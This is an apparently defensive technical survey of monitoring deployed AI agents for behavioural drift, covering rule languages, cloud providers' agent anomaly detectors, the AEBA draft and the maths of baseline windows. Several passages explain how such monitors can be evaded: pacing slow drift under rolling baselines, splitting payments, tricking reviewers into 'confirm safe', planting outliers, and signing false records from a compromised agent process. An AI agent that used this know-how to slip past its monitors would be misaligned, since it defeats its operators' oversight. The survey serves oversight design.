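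The robot agent received hazardous instructions in ten categories. Without rules, it carried out 69% of those that would damage property and up to 79% in other categories. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the result shows that the language can express and enforce such rules, but not that anyone would have thought of them beforehand.

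In a test with a coding agent, the agent responded to risky requests by trying to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The share is 91% if two of the 25 categories are excluded because their programs did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 to run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The proportion would probably be much higher in ordinary use, since every request in the test was risky.

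AgentSpec responds only if all the checks in a rule are true, so a company translating the purchasing rule has to write two rules, one for suppliers that are not approved and one for payments above $5,000. A single rule with both checks would stop only payments above $5,000 to unapproved suppliers.

### Contracts over a whole session

Some requirements concern several steps. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, express them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. In their notation, a rule for the purchasing agents might be

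G(pay → F update_stock),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Every payment must therefore have a stock update after it. Their system, ContrAgent, converts each rule into a state machine and follows it through the trace. After a payment, the obligation remains open, and the agent violates the rule only if the session ends without an update. ContrAgent can report this violation but cannot prevent it by blocking the payment. It can block a payment made before the required approval, because no later step would correct that.

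ContrAgent can also keep running totals. The $5,000 limit on each payment does not stop an agent from splitting a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000, but a limit on the session's total does. If the supplier instead sends three invoices and each is handled in a separate session, the total resets to zero each time.

These rules are called contracts because they separate what the agent must do from what it may assume about its environment. For example, the agent must pay only approved suppliers, on the assumption that the supplier database returns valid data. If the database fails, ContrAgent records a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent's accuracy on four benchmarks was competitive with that of language-model judges and other safeguards. Because ContrAgent doesn't use a model to check the contracts, it produces the same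 result for the same input and takes far less time per call.

Another approach accepts that agents will not always comply. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that contracts for ordinary software do not transfer directly to agents, because agents receive instructions in natural language and may act differently each time. An earlier framework by Bhardwaj therefore distinguishes hard conditions from soft ones, includes recovery steps and defines compliance in terms of probability. Defining compliance this way suits a requirement such as a polite tone, but it is less suitable for payments, where a 99% compliance rate would still allow three violations a day among 300 daily invoices.

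### Drift as departure from every acceptable execution

A specification can also describe complete runs instead of individual rules. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, start from the set of all acceptable ways to carry out a task. They treat two runs as equivalent if they differ only in the order of independent lookups, or if they use different tools to reach the same result. Drift begins at step d if

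- at least one acceptable execution matches the run at every step before d, and
- every acceptable execution differs from the run at step d or later.

Taken literally, the two conditions can also hold for steps before the onset. For example, a run that first goes wrong at step 5 also differs at "step 3 or later". The onset must therefore be the latest step that satisfies both conditions.

For example, a purchasing agent may be allowed to pay for materials and update the stock in either order. An agent that updates the stock first has not drifted, because its actions so far still match an acceptable execution. If it then pays an unknown supplier, drift begins with the payment. Comparing the run with a single model solution that pays first would have flagged the harmless stock update. Unlike Rath's stability index, this definition counts an agent that has always paid the wrong supplier as drifting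 in every run.

El Hamraoui and colleagues distinguish three types of drift by what it takes to recover:

- The agent has only read information, and the cause was temporary. Restarting from an earlier step is enough.
- The agent has only read information, but the cause is still there, such as an email with hidden instructions. The restarted agent needs a warning about it.
- The agent has changed something outside itself. Deleting a payment from the agent's record does not bring the money back, so the system refers the case to a person.

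Nobody has a complete list of acceptable executions for real work, and neither does the proposed recovery system. A small language model judges whether each step fits the task, starting from a suspected onset that a separate drift detector must supply. The definition is therefore useful for deciding what a monitor should find, but it does not provide a way to find it. TrajAD does not need a complete list because it uses correct solutions only as training data.

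Describing acceptable results may be more practical. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract has five parts: the conditions under which the agent starts, the request it receives, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading the run and the limits it must respect. Acceptable outcomes can include declining a task or referring it to a person. For a late invoice, the company might accept either payment to the approved supplier after a person agrees or a referral still awaiting an answer. It would not have to list every order in which the agent could look up the details.

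### Example sentences as a specification

Plain-language examples are the least formal kind of specification. In *Nautilus Compass*, the stored examples are short sentences called anchors. The system converts them and each new prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates

drift score = similarity to wanted anchors − similarity to unwanted anchors.

Each similarity is a weighted average over the three best-matching anchors. A score below −0.032 triggers an alert, as does a very close match with any single unwanted anchor. The system then adds the alert to the agent's context.

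This score measures the user's prompt, not what the agent does, although the system is described as a drift detector for agents. If the purchasing agents receive the prompt "process this invoice" for every invoice, they get the same score whether they pay the right supplier or the wrong one.

The wording of the anchors affected accuracy the most. The table shows the successive versions, tested on 100 prompts written for this test, half of them examples of bad practice.

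| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abstract maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness" | 0.51 |
| Concrete first-person sentences about tasks | 0.79 |
| Three best matches instead of the average of all anchors | 0.79 |
| A multilingual model for converting text to numbers | 0.84 |
| Ten more anchors based on errors in the test | 0.92 |

The maxims did no better than chance, apparently because they did not resemble the way people write prompts. The last figure is too optimistic because the added anchors came from mistakes on the same 100 prompts. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the evaluation section says the results of that test are still to come.

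Better detection also did not clearly improve behavior. In a test with six language models and 20 prompts, adding the alerts changed the average safety rating by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. The models became better at not inventing earlier agreements with the user, but their ratings for refusing destructive actions fell slightly, possibly because the alert described the destructive action.

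### How specifications become outdated or looser

A learned baseline shifts as an agent's behavior drifts, because it learns from the behavior it monitors. A written limit of $5,000 per payment stays fixed, so if the agent's payments creep up from $4,000 to $5,001, the monitor flags the last one whether the increase took a day or a year.

A specification becomes outdated when the company's intentions change but nobody updates the text. If a manager decides to stop using a supplier but the supplier stays on the approved list, the monitor will keep accepting payments to it until someone corrects the list. Rules can also become too strict. If steel prices rise by 10%, an ordinary $4,600 invoice becomes $5,060, and every such invoice raises an alarm.

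The obvious response is to raise the limit, but repeated increases can have the same effect as absorption. Five increases of 10% turn $5,000 into $8,053, although each one may have seemed minor. Unlike with absorption, somebody decides on each increase, so the company can keep a record and compare the current limit with the original.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rule documents that an agent's owner defines and digitally signs. Each version is permanent, and signed receipts make the system's decisions verifiable. This prevents anyone from changing the rules secretly, though the owner can still sign an unwise change. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps limits that change often in a file separate from the agent's contract, with its own version history. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a payment limit has changed while the agent's duties have not,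 provided that changes to the limits file are reviewed as closely as changes to the contract.

A rule can also become looser without any change to its text. "Pay only approved suppliers" depends on a list, and anyone who can edit the list can change what the rule permits. If the purchasing agents can add suppliers, an agent that receives a false invoice could approve the sender and then pay it. The company therefore has to protect the list as carefully as the rule.

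User feedback can also make the anchors in *Nautilus Compass* less strict, so they are partly a learned baseline. When a user marks an alert as false, the system cuts the weight of the unwanted anchor that triggered it by 30% and adds the prompt as a new example of wanted behavior. Three such marks reduce an anchor's weight to about a third. The new anchors take effect automatically only if they raise the AUROC on the test prompts by more than 0.005, and a log records the changes. This test offers limited protection, because a mistaken change may not affect any of its 100 prompts.

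### Objections to written rules

No one can foresee everything an agent might do. The purchasing rule does not mention late invoices, so it did not cover the agents that became lenient about them. How serious such a gap is depends on whether the specification allows actions it does not mention. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule prohibits, so a forgotten hazard goes unnoticed. Fingerd's file rule prohibits everything that is not on its list, so a forgotten case causes a false alarm, which somebody will notice and can correct. Such a list is practical for a program that needs only a few files, but an agent is useful partly because it can find its own way to complete a task. A company could still restrict its agents to certain tools and payees while leaving them free to choose how to search for an order.

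Natural-language instructions are also hard to turn into exact rules. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son, but a new employee might also be called Bob. Their rule requires confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, which resolves the ambiguity but means someone has to maintain a list of family members. "Get good value" is harder to express as a rule. A rule could require three quotes for every purchase above $1,000, but an agent could comply by collecting three poor ones. The results for different anchors suggest that leaving such instructions in plain language is risky too, since rewriting them in a different style changed detection from chance to fairly good.

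When an instruction cannot be turned into an exact rule, a person or a model has to judge whether the agent followed it. A model's verdict may change from one run to the next, and the text that misled the agent may also mislead the model. El Hamraoui and colleagues list resistance to such influence as a requirement for any recovery system, and their own system uses a language model that reads the content of the agent's steps. Exact rules give the same verdict every time, but that verdict can be wrong. A rule that checks only the supplier's name, for example, will accept every payment to a fraudster who uses an approved name. It therefore makes sense to check supplier, account number and amount with exact rules, and to use a model only for questions such as whether the goods on an invoice match the order.

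Writing rules also takes work, though perhaps less than it seems. Bowen and colleagues found that one general specification, with small additions for individual programs, was enough to detect most of the attacks they studied. A company with 30 identical purchasing agents needs only one set of rules. Language models can also help write the rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a leading model in early 2025, write rules for the robot agent, 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of hazards. Newer models would probably do better. Someone should still review the rules, though omissions are harder to spot than mistakes.

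Harm that complies with every rule is the hardest to detect. The HTTP tunnel accounted for seven of the 30 attacks in the Stony Brook test, and the researchers detected it only after studying how it worked. Statistics like those Sekar and colleagues used would help if the harmful actions were unusually frequent, but not if an agent paid an approved supplier $4,900 once a month for goods that never arrived. A rule requiring proof of delivery before each payment would prevent this, but it would also block payments to suppliers the company has agreed to pay in advance.

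## Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's monitoring for deployed agents

A company whose agents run on a large cloud platform can use the provider's monitoring instead of building its own. This may appeal to the many security teams that told Abnormal AI they could not establish baselines. Microsoft and Google offer detectors made for agents, while Amazon mainly publishes guidance on using its general monitoring services for agents. The table groups the three providers' main methods, as documented in 2026, by what they compare an agent's behavior with.

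| Reference | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-history | Unfamiliar resources, sign-in spikes | Possibly the statistical filter | Baselines of each agent's metrics |
| Peer cohort | None | Possibly the statistical filter | None |
| Specification | Failed access attempts | Declared role and instructions | Scores for following policy and using expected tools |
| Outside information | Risky users, known attacks, an administrator's verdict | Known malicious actions, in a separate product | Known malicious addresses |

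### Microsoft's six detections

Entra ID is Microsoft's service for managing identities and their access rights. Its protection for agents learns a baseline of each agent's normal activity and then looks for deviations. Microsoft lists six detections, but only two of them clearly depend on that baseline:

- Unfamiliar resource access means that an agent used something it doesn't usually use. A purchasing agent that opened the payroll files would be an example.
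- A sign-in spike means that an agent signed in more often than usual.
- A failed access attempt means that an agent tried to reach something it had no authorization for. The access rights are a specification.
- A sign-in by a risky user means that the agent acted for a person whose own account may be compromised.
- Threat intelligence covers activity that matches attack patterns Microsoft already knows.
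- "Confirmed compromised" records an administrator's decision.

Failed attempts are less informative when access rights are looser. If someone has mistakenly given the purchasing agents access to payroll, an agent that opens the payroll files causes no failed attempt, so only the baseline could reveal the access.

The two baseline detections also cover only sign-ins and the resources an agent uses. An agent that pays a fraudulent supplier through its usual payment system signs in as often as before and uses the same resources.

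Entra uses the detections to assign each agent a risk level of low, medium or high, and Microsoft supplies a policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. As of May 2026, all six detections were offline, meaning that Entra evaluated activity after it happened, so the policy could block an agent's next sign-in but not the one that triggered the detection.

### What a reviewer's verdict changes

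A reviewer who considers the flagged activity harmless can close the alarm in two ways. "Confirm safe" marks the alarm as a false positive, and the system should then avoid flagging similar activity. After "Dismiss risk", the system should continue to flag similar activity. Microsoft makes the same distinction for sign-ins. Its example of a reason to dismiss is a known penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, so the alarm is correct even though nobody means harm.

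When a reviewer selects "Confirm safe", their judgment becomes part of the reference. Suppose a false invoice causes a purchasing agent to open the file of suppliers' bank details for the first time. Entra flags the access, but the reviewer sees that the agent was processing an invoice and confirms it as safe. Entra may then not flag the agent when it opens the file again to change an account number.

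Wrongly choosing "confirm safe" is much harder to notice than wrongly choosing "dismiss risk". If a reviewer dismisses something that really is routine, the alarm returns and the reviewer can reconsider, but after a reviewer confirms harmful activity as safe, nothing happens to reveal the mistake. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of harmful events and the same harmful activity would trigger three alarms. With "dismiss risk", the activity escapes only if all three reviews are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1% if the reviews are independent. With "confirm safe", one mistake at the first alarm is enough, so the probability is 10%. Real reviews are not independent, since a reviewer who accepted an explanation last week will probably accept it again, but a second reviewer might not.

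An adversary could exploit this to poison the baseline through a human reviewer. A fake supplier might send several invoices that make the agent look up bank details without changing anything, then wait until a reviewer confirms the lookups as safe.

Microsoft does not define "similar", so the damage from one mistaken verdict might be limited to one agent and one file, or extend to all 30 purchasing agents. "Dismiss risk" may not give full protection either, because daily use of a file would become part of a rolling baseline whatever the reviewer chose.

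It seems safest to dismiss harmless alarms by default and confirm them as safe only when somebody has approved the activity itself. A company should also export the detections, because Entra keeps them for at most 90 days and the company may need to recheck older alarms if it discovers that a reviewer was deceived.

### Google's filter and judge

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection examines traces, including prompts and responses, so it has far more information about each session than a count of sign-ins. It was in private preview in September 2026 and, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, still was in early December. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

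1. A filter made of statistical and small machine-learning models looks for unusual sessions.
2. A language model, the judge, evaluates the flagged sessions and explains its verdicts.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls and their inputs.

The system looks for misused tools, abused privileges, endless loops and excessive use of resources. It also looks for "rogue agents", which abandon their declared role, bypass safeguards or deviate from their instructions. The check for rogue agents compares behavior with a specification, but Google does not say what the filter compares sessions with. It could be the agent's own past, other agents or a general model of normal sessions.

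*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool that lists items in stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalog. These calls may cause no errors and break no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual.

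If the catalog has 5,000 items, this takes 50 calls. A filter that counts calls would flag the session if the agent normally makes three or four. The judge then has to decide whether the user was taking inventory or copying the catalog for a competitor. The tool calls are identical in both cases, so the verdict depends on the conversation, the agent's instructions and any information about the user in the trace.

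Now suppose the user asks for only 300 items a day and finishes in 17 days. Each session contains three calls, and nothing obvious in these sessions would make the filter flag them, so the judge may never read them. The filter could also miss a purchasing agent that has always paid an unapproved supplier, because the agent reads the invoice, finds the order, pays and updates the stock like every other agent. A judge with the company's rule and supplier list could recognize the violation at once, but only if the filter passed it the session.

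Layered screening saves a lot of work in return. The large operator has 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them bad. If the filter flags 5% of the normal sessions and six of the bad ones, the judge processes about 5,000 sessions instead of 100,000. If the judge then flags 90% of the bad sessions it receives and 2% of the normal ones, it raises about 105 alarms, of which about five are real. That is about one in 20, compared with one in a hundred for the single monitor in the earlier example. However, improving the judge would not help detect the other four bad sessions, because the filter never passes them on.

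A company could reduce this problem by sending the judge a random sample of sessions that the filter considers ordinary. Sampling 5% of the 30 purchasing agents' 300 daily invoices would add 15 sessions a day. If one agent paid an unapproved supplier once a day, the sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one of those payments within 30 days. Google Cloud writes that the filter serves "to down-sample baseline traffic", which might mean that some ordinary sessions get through, but it describes the judge as evaluating flagged sessions.

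### Google's test and planned rules

In December, Google added a detector for wasted tokens that uses the same two steps. It checks every session for signs such as a sharp rise in token use from one reply to the next, then has the language model Gemini read the unusual ones. A lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts may use as many tokens as someone who keeps asking for pointless rewrites, so a token count alone cannot tell them apart. The checks run about two minutes behind the conversation, which is long enough for a purchasing agent to complete a payment, although PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* had described the system as working in real time.

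Pogorelec reports Google's test of this detector on simulated reviews of legal documents. The share of deliberately wasteful sessions that Google caught rose from 29% to 76%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. This is good evidence that reading the conversation helps, but little evidence about other kinds of misbehavior. "No additional" false alarms also doesn't establish how many there were before.

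Each finding contains a score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly. A company can check the scores against its own reviews of the findings. If the scores are accurate, about nine in ten findings with a score of 0.9 should be true anomalies.

Customers have little control over the reference so far. Google's API documentation, *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents*, lists settings for the agent's identity, the location of its logs and whether monitoring is on. It lists none for a reference window, an alarm threshold or a reviewer's verdict, so Google's system has no documented equivalent of "confirm safe".

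Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, an engineer at Google, told customers to expect detectors that they can write themselves, in plain language and exact rules, and test on past traffic. Such a test would be useful but could mislead. If an agent has paid an unapproved supplier 200 times, a correct new rule would flag all 200 payments, and someone who assumed that past traffic was normal might mistake them for false alarms and relax the rule.

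Google already offers other references in separate products, and these don't depend on a session being statistically unusual. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe written policies that a company can enforce on its agents through a gateway. Its *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists known malicious actions, such as a command that searches for passwords and private keys.

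### Amazon's advice on rolling baselines

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, advises customers to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends tracking metrics such as how often the agent chooses each tool and how often it refers work to a person. It also suggests comparing the dates of anomalies with those of model and configuration changes, which would help a reviewer find the cause.

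A four-week period would include the last day of a quarter less than a third of the time, so the first quarter-end rush could still look anomalous.

AWS then recommends updating the baseline continually, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous", which is a fair warning for agents whose duties have changed permanently. AWS also says this kind of monitoring will catch gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising rate of referrals, but the absorption calculation for IDES gives reason to doubt that.

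The table applies that calculation to several ways of updating. The middle column shows the expected distance from normal once steady drift has filled the window, with no other variation. The last column adds ordinary variation and assumes a drift of 0.1 deviations a day. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alarm at three.

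| Baseline | Upper limit | Drift of 0.1 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Last 7 days, updated daily | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Last 30 days, updated daily | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Last 90 days, updated daily | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Last 4 weeks, updated every 4 weeks | 5.1 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Frozen | None | 3.0 after 30 days, 9.0 after 90 |

With daily updates, the deviation caused by steady drift levels off below the critical threshold, however fast the drift, and a short window is especially bad at revealing slow drift. Random variation would still push the drifting agent with a 30-day window over the warning threshold about one day in seven, compared with about one in 40 without drift. Someone who counted each agent's warnings might notice the increase, but 30 agents with five measures each would produce about seven warnings a day even if nothing had changed.

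The two aims conflict less if the baseline stays fixed between updates. With an update every four weeks, the slow drift reaches the warning threshold on day 13 after each update and the critical threshold on day 26. The next update resets the measured drift to about 1.1, so the company has to investigate before accepting the new data. AWS's phrase "monthly rolling windows" could describe either this schedule or a window that moves every day, and that difference matters more than the choice between a week and a month.

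Amazon's monitoring service, CloudWatch, may be less suited to detecting gradual change than anything listed in the table. AWS says CloudWatch produces bands of expected values that adapt to seasonality and trends. Adapting to seasonality helps with the quarter-end rush, given enough history. But if the band follows a trend, an agent whose calls rise steadily is behaving as expected, and might be flagged only when the rise stops.

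AWS also recommends some fixed multiples, such as an alarm when tool calls reach three times the baseline rate. These work for sudden failures, but not always for gradual change. If a purchasing agent starts at 40 calls a day and adds 0.4 each day, its calls never exceed their 30-day average by more than about 14%, so the alarm never goes off. With the baseline fixed at the original 40 calls, it would go off after 200 days.

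AWS acknowledges that operational metrics may not show gradual cost increases, and recommends a second detector that monitors the bill for them. But the bill would not reveal payments to the wrong supplier.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* adds a written standard, which can stay fixed, as a reference. Automated evaluators can score whether an agent follows company policy, uses the expected tools and completes its task. AWS recommends watching for a sudden drop in these scores. If the alarm only compares each score with recent ones, it could miss a gradual decline from 95% to 70% over six months, even though the evaluators apply the same standard throughout. An alarm set at a fixed minimum, such as 90%, would catch the decline.

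For serious alarms, AWS recommends automatically saving the agent's memory and open sessions, revoking its access and warning the systems that depend on it, all within minutes. It also recommends that more than one person approve reactivating the agent. The same rule would make sense for Entra's "confirm safe", which can have a longer-lasting effect than reactivating one agent.

### Error rates that the providers have not published

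Microsoft publishes no detection rate or false alarm rate for its agent detections, and no window length or update rule for the baseline. Google has published figures for wasteful sessions, but no false alarm rate and no comparable figures for rogue agents or misused tools. Amazon recommends windows and thresholds but has published no measurements of how well they work on agents. Nobody outside the three companies appears to have published a test of these tools.

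Some secrecy is understandable, because an adversary who knows a monitor's window and threshold can calculate how fast to change an agent's behavior without triggering an alert. But Google publishes the training periods for a less sensitive product, its web statistics service Google Analytics. The help page *Anomaly detection* lists two weeks for hourly anomalies, 90 days for daily ones and 32 weeks for weekly ones. With the same information about an agent monitor, a company could at least calculate how much slow drift the monitor would miss.

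Without it, a company has to run its own test. If it plants 20 independent examples of one kind of misbehavior and the monitor catches them all, the detection rate for that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal sessions without an alarm, or ten days of invoices for the 30 purchasing agents. The planted examples should include a slow change as well as sudden ones. In Entra, the reviewer should close these alarms with "dismiss risk", because confirming them as safe would cause the system to ignore the behavior the company was testing for.

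## The AEBA draft: own history, peers and rules in one design

A company that prefers to build its own monitor can start from a published design. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) describes a monitor that compares an agent with its own past and with its peers, and also applies written rules.

Raza Sharif, the founder of the security company CyberSecAI, submitted the AEBA draft in April 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an Internet-Draft, a type of working document that, according to the IETF, anyone can write and that has no formal status. No IETF working group has adopted it. The August revision changed little except the dates and a contact address, and neither version reports any tests. CyberSecAI sells a product based on the design. According to Sharif's blog post *AEBA*, the record format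 is open, while the company's detection and scoring method is "patent supported". The draft therefore specifies what a monitor should record and compare, but leaves much of the scoring unspecified.

### NADIR at Los Alamos

The combination of profiles and rules is at least 34 years old. *NADIR* (Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, 1992) described a system that monitored a network of nearly 4,000 users at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Each week it summarized every user's activity in 147 fields, and the whole network's activity hour by hour. It then checked both kinds of profile against rules based on interviews with security staff and statistics about average users. One rule flagged users whose share of failed logins was far above average. Another flagged a burst of logins under unknown user numbers across the whole network, which no single user's profile would show.

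Each rule a user triggered added points to that user's "Level-of-Interest", and auditors received a list of the highest scorers with the rules they had triggered. Hochberg and colleagues called the false positive rate high but acceptable for a list short enough to review quickly. In more than two years, they learned of no misuse within NADIR's scope that it had missed, but they had few other ways to find any. NADIR did not compare users with their own past, although a component to learn each user's typical behavior was planned.

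### What the draft specifies

AEBA adds that component, along with protection for the records. Its design has five parts:

1. **Signed records.** Each record gives the agent, the time and the action, and has a serial number. It also contains a hash of the previous record, which is a short code computed from that record's contents. Anyone who deletes or alters an old record breaks the chain. A cryptographic signature shows which key produced the record.
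2. **Two baselines.** One covers 24 hours and the other 90 days. Both include the number of events per minute, the mix of event types, the number of different tools and the concentration of payments on a few recipients.
3. **Peer groups.** A recognized authority signs a list of the group's members, with its purpose and period of validity, so an agent cannot simply claim to belong to a more permissive group.
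4. **A deviation score.** Every event gets a score from 0 to 1, a weighted combination of four components: event rate, event type, choice of tool and agreement with peers. Whoever builds the monitor chooses the weights.
5. **Detection rules.** These describe known malicious patterns, such as a sudden rise in payments or in the number of agents that one agent creates.

The signatures protect a record from later changes, but they don't ensure that it was true when written. In the product that Sharif's blog post describes, the agent's own process normally observes its behavior and signs the records. An attacker who controls that process could sign false records without breaking the chain. The draft also lets the host, the environment in which the agent runs, sign instead, which is safer if the attacker controls only the agent.

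A single outlier can distort the deviation score, because 1.0 stands for the largest deviation observed during the baseline window. Suppose the score is proportional to the deviation, and the purchasing agent's largest deviation in that window was five standard deviations. A new deviation of four then scores 0.8. If a fault makes the agent repeat a call 80 times in one day, that day is 20 standard deviations above normal, and a deviation of four scores only 0.2 until that day leaves the window. An adversary could cause such a fault on purpose.

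### The payment-agent example

The draft illustrates the design with an agent for an online shop. The agent makes 95% of its payments through the payment service Stripe, typically for about $40. It produces eight events a minute, 40% of which are payments. Then a malicious prompt makes it attempt repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient through another service, x402. The monitor notices four things:

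- The agent rarely uses this payment service.
- The recipient is new.
- There are 15 events in 30 seconds, a rate of 30 a minute instead of eight.
- All of these events are payments.

Together they push the score over the alarm threshold, and the monitor recommends suspending the agent. Sharif gives neither the weights nor the threshold, so readers can't check this result. But almost any monitor should notice this burst. If events occur independently, an agent that averages four events in 30 seconds produces 15 or more about once in 50,000 such periods. Reacting in time is harder, because the draft does not require the monitor to score a payment before it goes through, and 15 payments of $5,000 total $75,000.

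An attacker who wanted only one payment would be much harder to detect. The event rate and the mix of events would look normal. The unusual payment service would be weak evidence, because the agent makes about 190 payments an hour and about ten of them don't go through Stripe. The draft suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each recipient's share, but one new recipient would hardly change it. If the agent divides 1,500 payments a day evenly among ten recipients, the index is 0.100. Even 15 payments to a new recipient would lower it to 0.098. The index would rise only if the monitor calculated it for the burst alone.

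The clearest sign is the amount, which is 125 times the usual payment, but none of the four observations uses it. The draft's minimum baseline fields don't include payment size, though a company can add it. Adding it would help the online shop more than the company with the purchasing agents, whose ordinary payments already run to thousands of dollars.

### Two baselines as a defense against poisoning

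An adversary can also change the agent's behavior slowly. The draft mainly addresses this by treating a "significant divergence" between the 24-hour and 90-day baselines as a warning. Bach and Maloof's *Paired learners for concept drift* similarly pairs a learner that uses all its experience with one that uses only a short recent window. When the recent-window learner becomes sufficiently more accurate, it replaces the other. AEBA instead raises an alarm when the baselines diverge, which suits a safety monitor better, provided that the long baseline preserves the old behavior.

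That depends on whether the 90-day window is fixed or moves, which the draft leaves open. The draft calls the 24-hour baseline "rolling" and the 90-day one a "reference window", but a reference window can be either. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests for drift in online retail data, distinguishes sliding reference windows from fixed ones. The draft also sets no threshold for a significant divergence.

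The following calculation, which is not Sharif's, extends the earlier one for a plain window to a pair of baselines. It assumes that the 90-day baseline rolls forward. Once steady drift has filled that window, the long baseline's mean is about 45 days' drift behind the short baseline's, and its data have a standard deviation of about 26 days' drift. The gap is therefore √3, or about 1.7, standard deviations at any speed of drift, so drift alone never reaches a threshold of two. The table adds ordinary variation and covers the period before the window fills. The slow drift is 0.1 of the original standard deviation a day, or 0.4 calls for the purchasing agent, and the fast drift is ten times that.

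| Day of drift | Slow, rolling 90 days | Slow, frozen | Fast, rolling 90 days | Fast, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.3 | 2.73 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.57 | 2.0 | 3.37 | 20 |
| 38 | 1.91 | 3.8 | 2.48 | 38 |
| 60 | 1.76 | 6.0 | 1.96 | 60 |
| 90 | 1.60 | 9.0 | 1.71 | 90 |
| 365 | 1.60 | 36.5 | 1.71 | 365 |

With a rolling long baseline, the gap for the fast drift stays above two deviations for about eight weeks, so the pair gives a company a fair chance to notice it. The expected gap for the slow drift never reaches two deviations. Random variation would still push it past two about one day in eight, but this also happens one day in 22 for an agent that isn't drifting. With a frozen long baseline, the gap for the slow drift reaches two deviations on day 20 and keeps growing.

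Lowering the threshold to 1.5 would catch more drift, but 30 stable agents would then trigger about four false alarms a day on each measure. The draft instead suggests varying thresholds at random so that an adversary cannot stay just below them. If the monitor drew a new threshold between 1.5 and 2.5 every day, the threshold would be below 1.7 one day in five, and false alarms would rise only from about 1.4 to 1.6 a day.

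A simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* shows that a score based on a rolling reference can fall while an agent is still drifting. One detector compared a scripted agent's choice of tools with the agent's own rolling history. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by step 299, while a score based on a frozen snapshot continued to rise. The two scores use different scales, so only their direction is comparable.

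Paired baselines are already in use elsewhere. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for product recommendations at a large US retailer, in which a language model rates recommendations from 1 to 10. The monitor issues a warning when the average rating over the last seven days is at least one point below the average over the last 30. Because this threshold is a fixed number of points, it does not rise when ratings vary more, so the monitor can still detect fast drift. But under steady drift, the two averages differ by only 11.5 days' worth of drift. If ratings decline by 0.05 points a day, the gap is about 0.6 points and the monitor issues no warning, even after the average has fallen by three points in two months. Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgment and have not yet measured detection delays or false alarms. They also recommend periodically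 rescoring a fixed set of examples.

One compromise is to update the long baseline only while nothing seems wrong. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), a study of prediction models that gradually forget old data, describes a variant in which a slow average stops updating when a fast one moves too far from it, so the gap between them remains during sustained drift. Very slow drift can still go undetected. If the purchasing agent's 90-day baseline stops updating at a gap of eight calls a day, and the agent's daily calls rise by 0.17 each day, the gap never gets large enough to stop the updates. After a year, the agent makes about 102 calls a day instead of 40.

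A frozen baseline has practical problems too, especially if conditions at the start were unusual. *Q-TRACE* (Chongder, 2026) tested monitors for encrypted quantum links in an emulation on a quantum processor. With a reference recorded under different operating conditions, every monitor raised alarms on links that nobody had attacked. With a reference from matching conditions, the paper's own monitor detected all 14 attacks and raised no alarm in 66 cases without an attack. For the purchasing agents, a 90-day window is also slightly too short. Quarter-ends are 90 to 92 days apart, so at the end of a quarter, the previous 90 days usually just miss the last quarter-end rush.

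This sensitivity to the choice of data is a general problem. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector finds is a product of its windows and not necessarily of a change in the underlying process. They add that people can seldom verify an alarm afterward. An independent record of what changed and when would make this easier.

### Signed deployment events

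The draft requires the system to produce such a record, a signed deployment event, whenever someone deploys new code, updates a dependency or changes the model. If an agent's baseline shifts abruptly with no deployment event before it, the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose all 30 purchasing agents become lenient on late invoices one Tuesday. A signed deployment event for a model update that morning gives the reviewer a likely cause. If there is no such event, someone may have replaced a component without permission.

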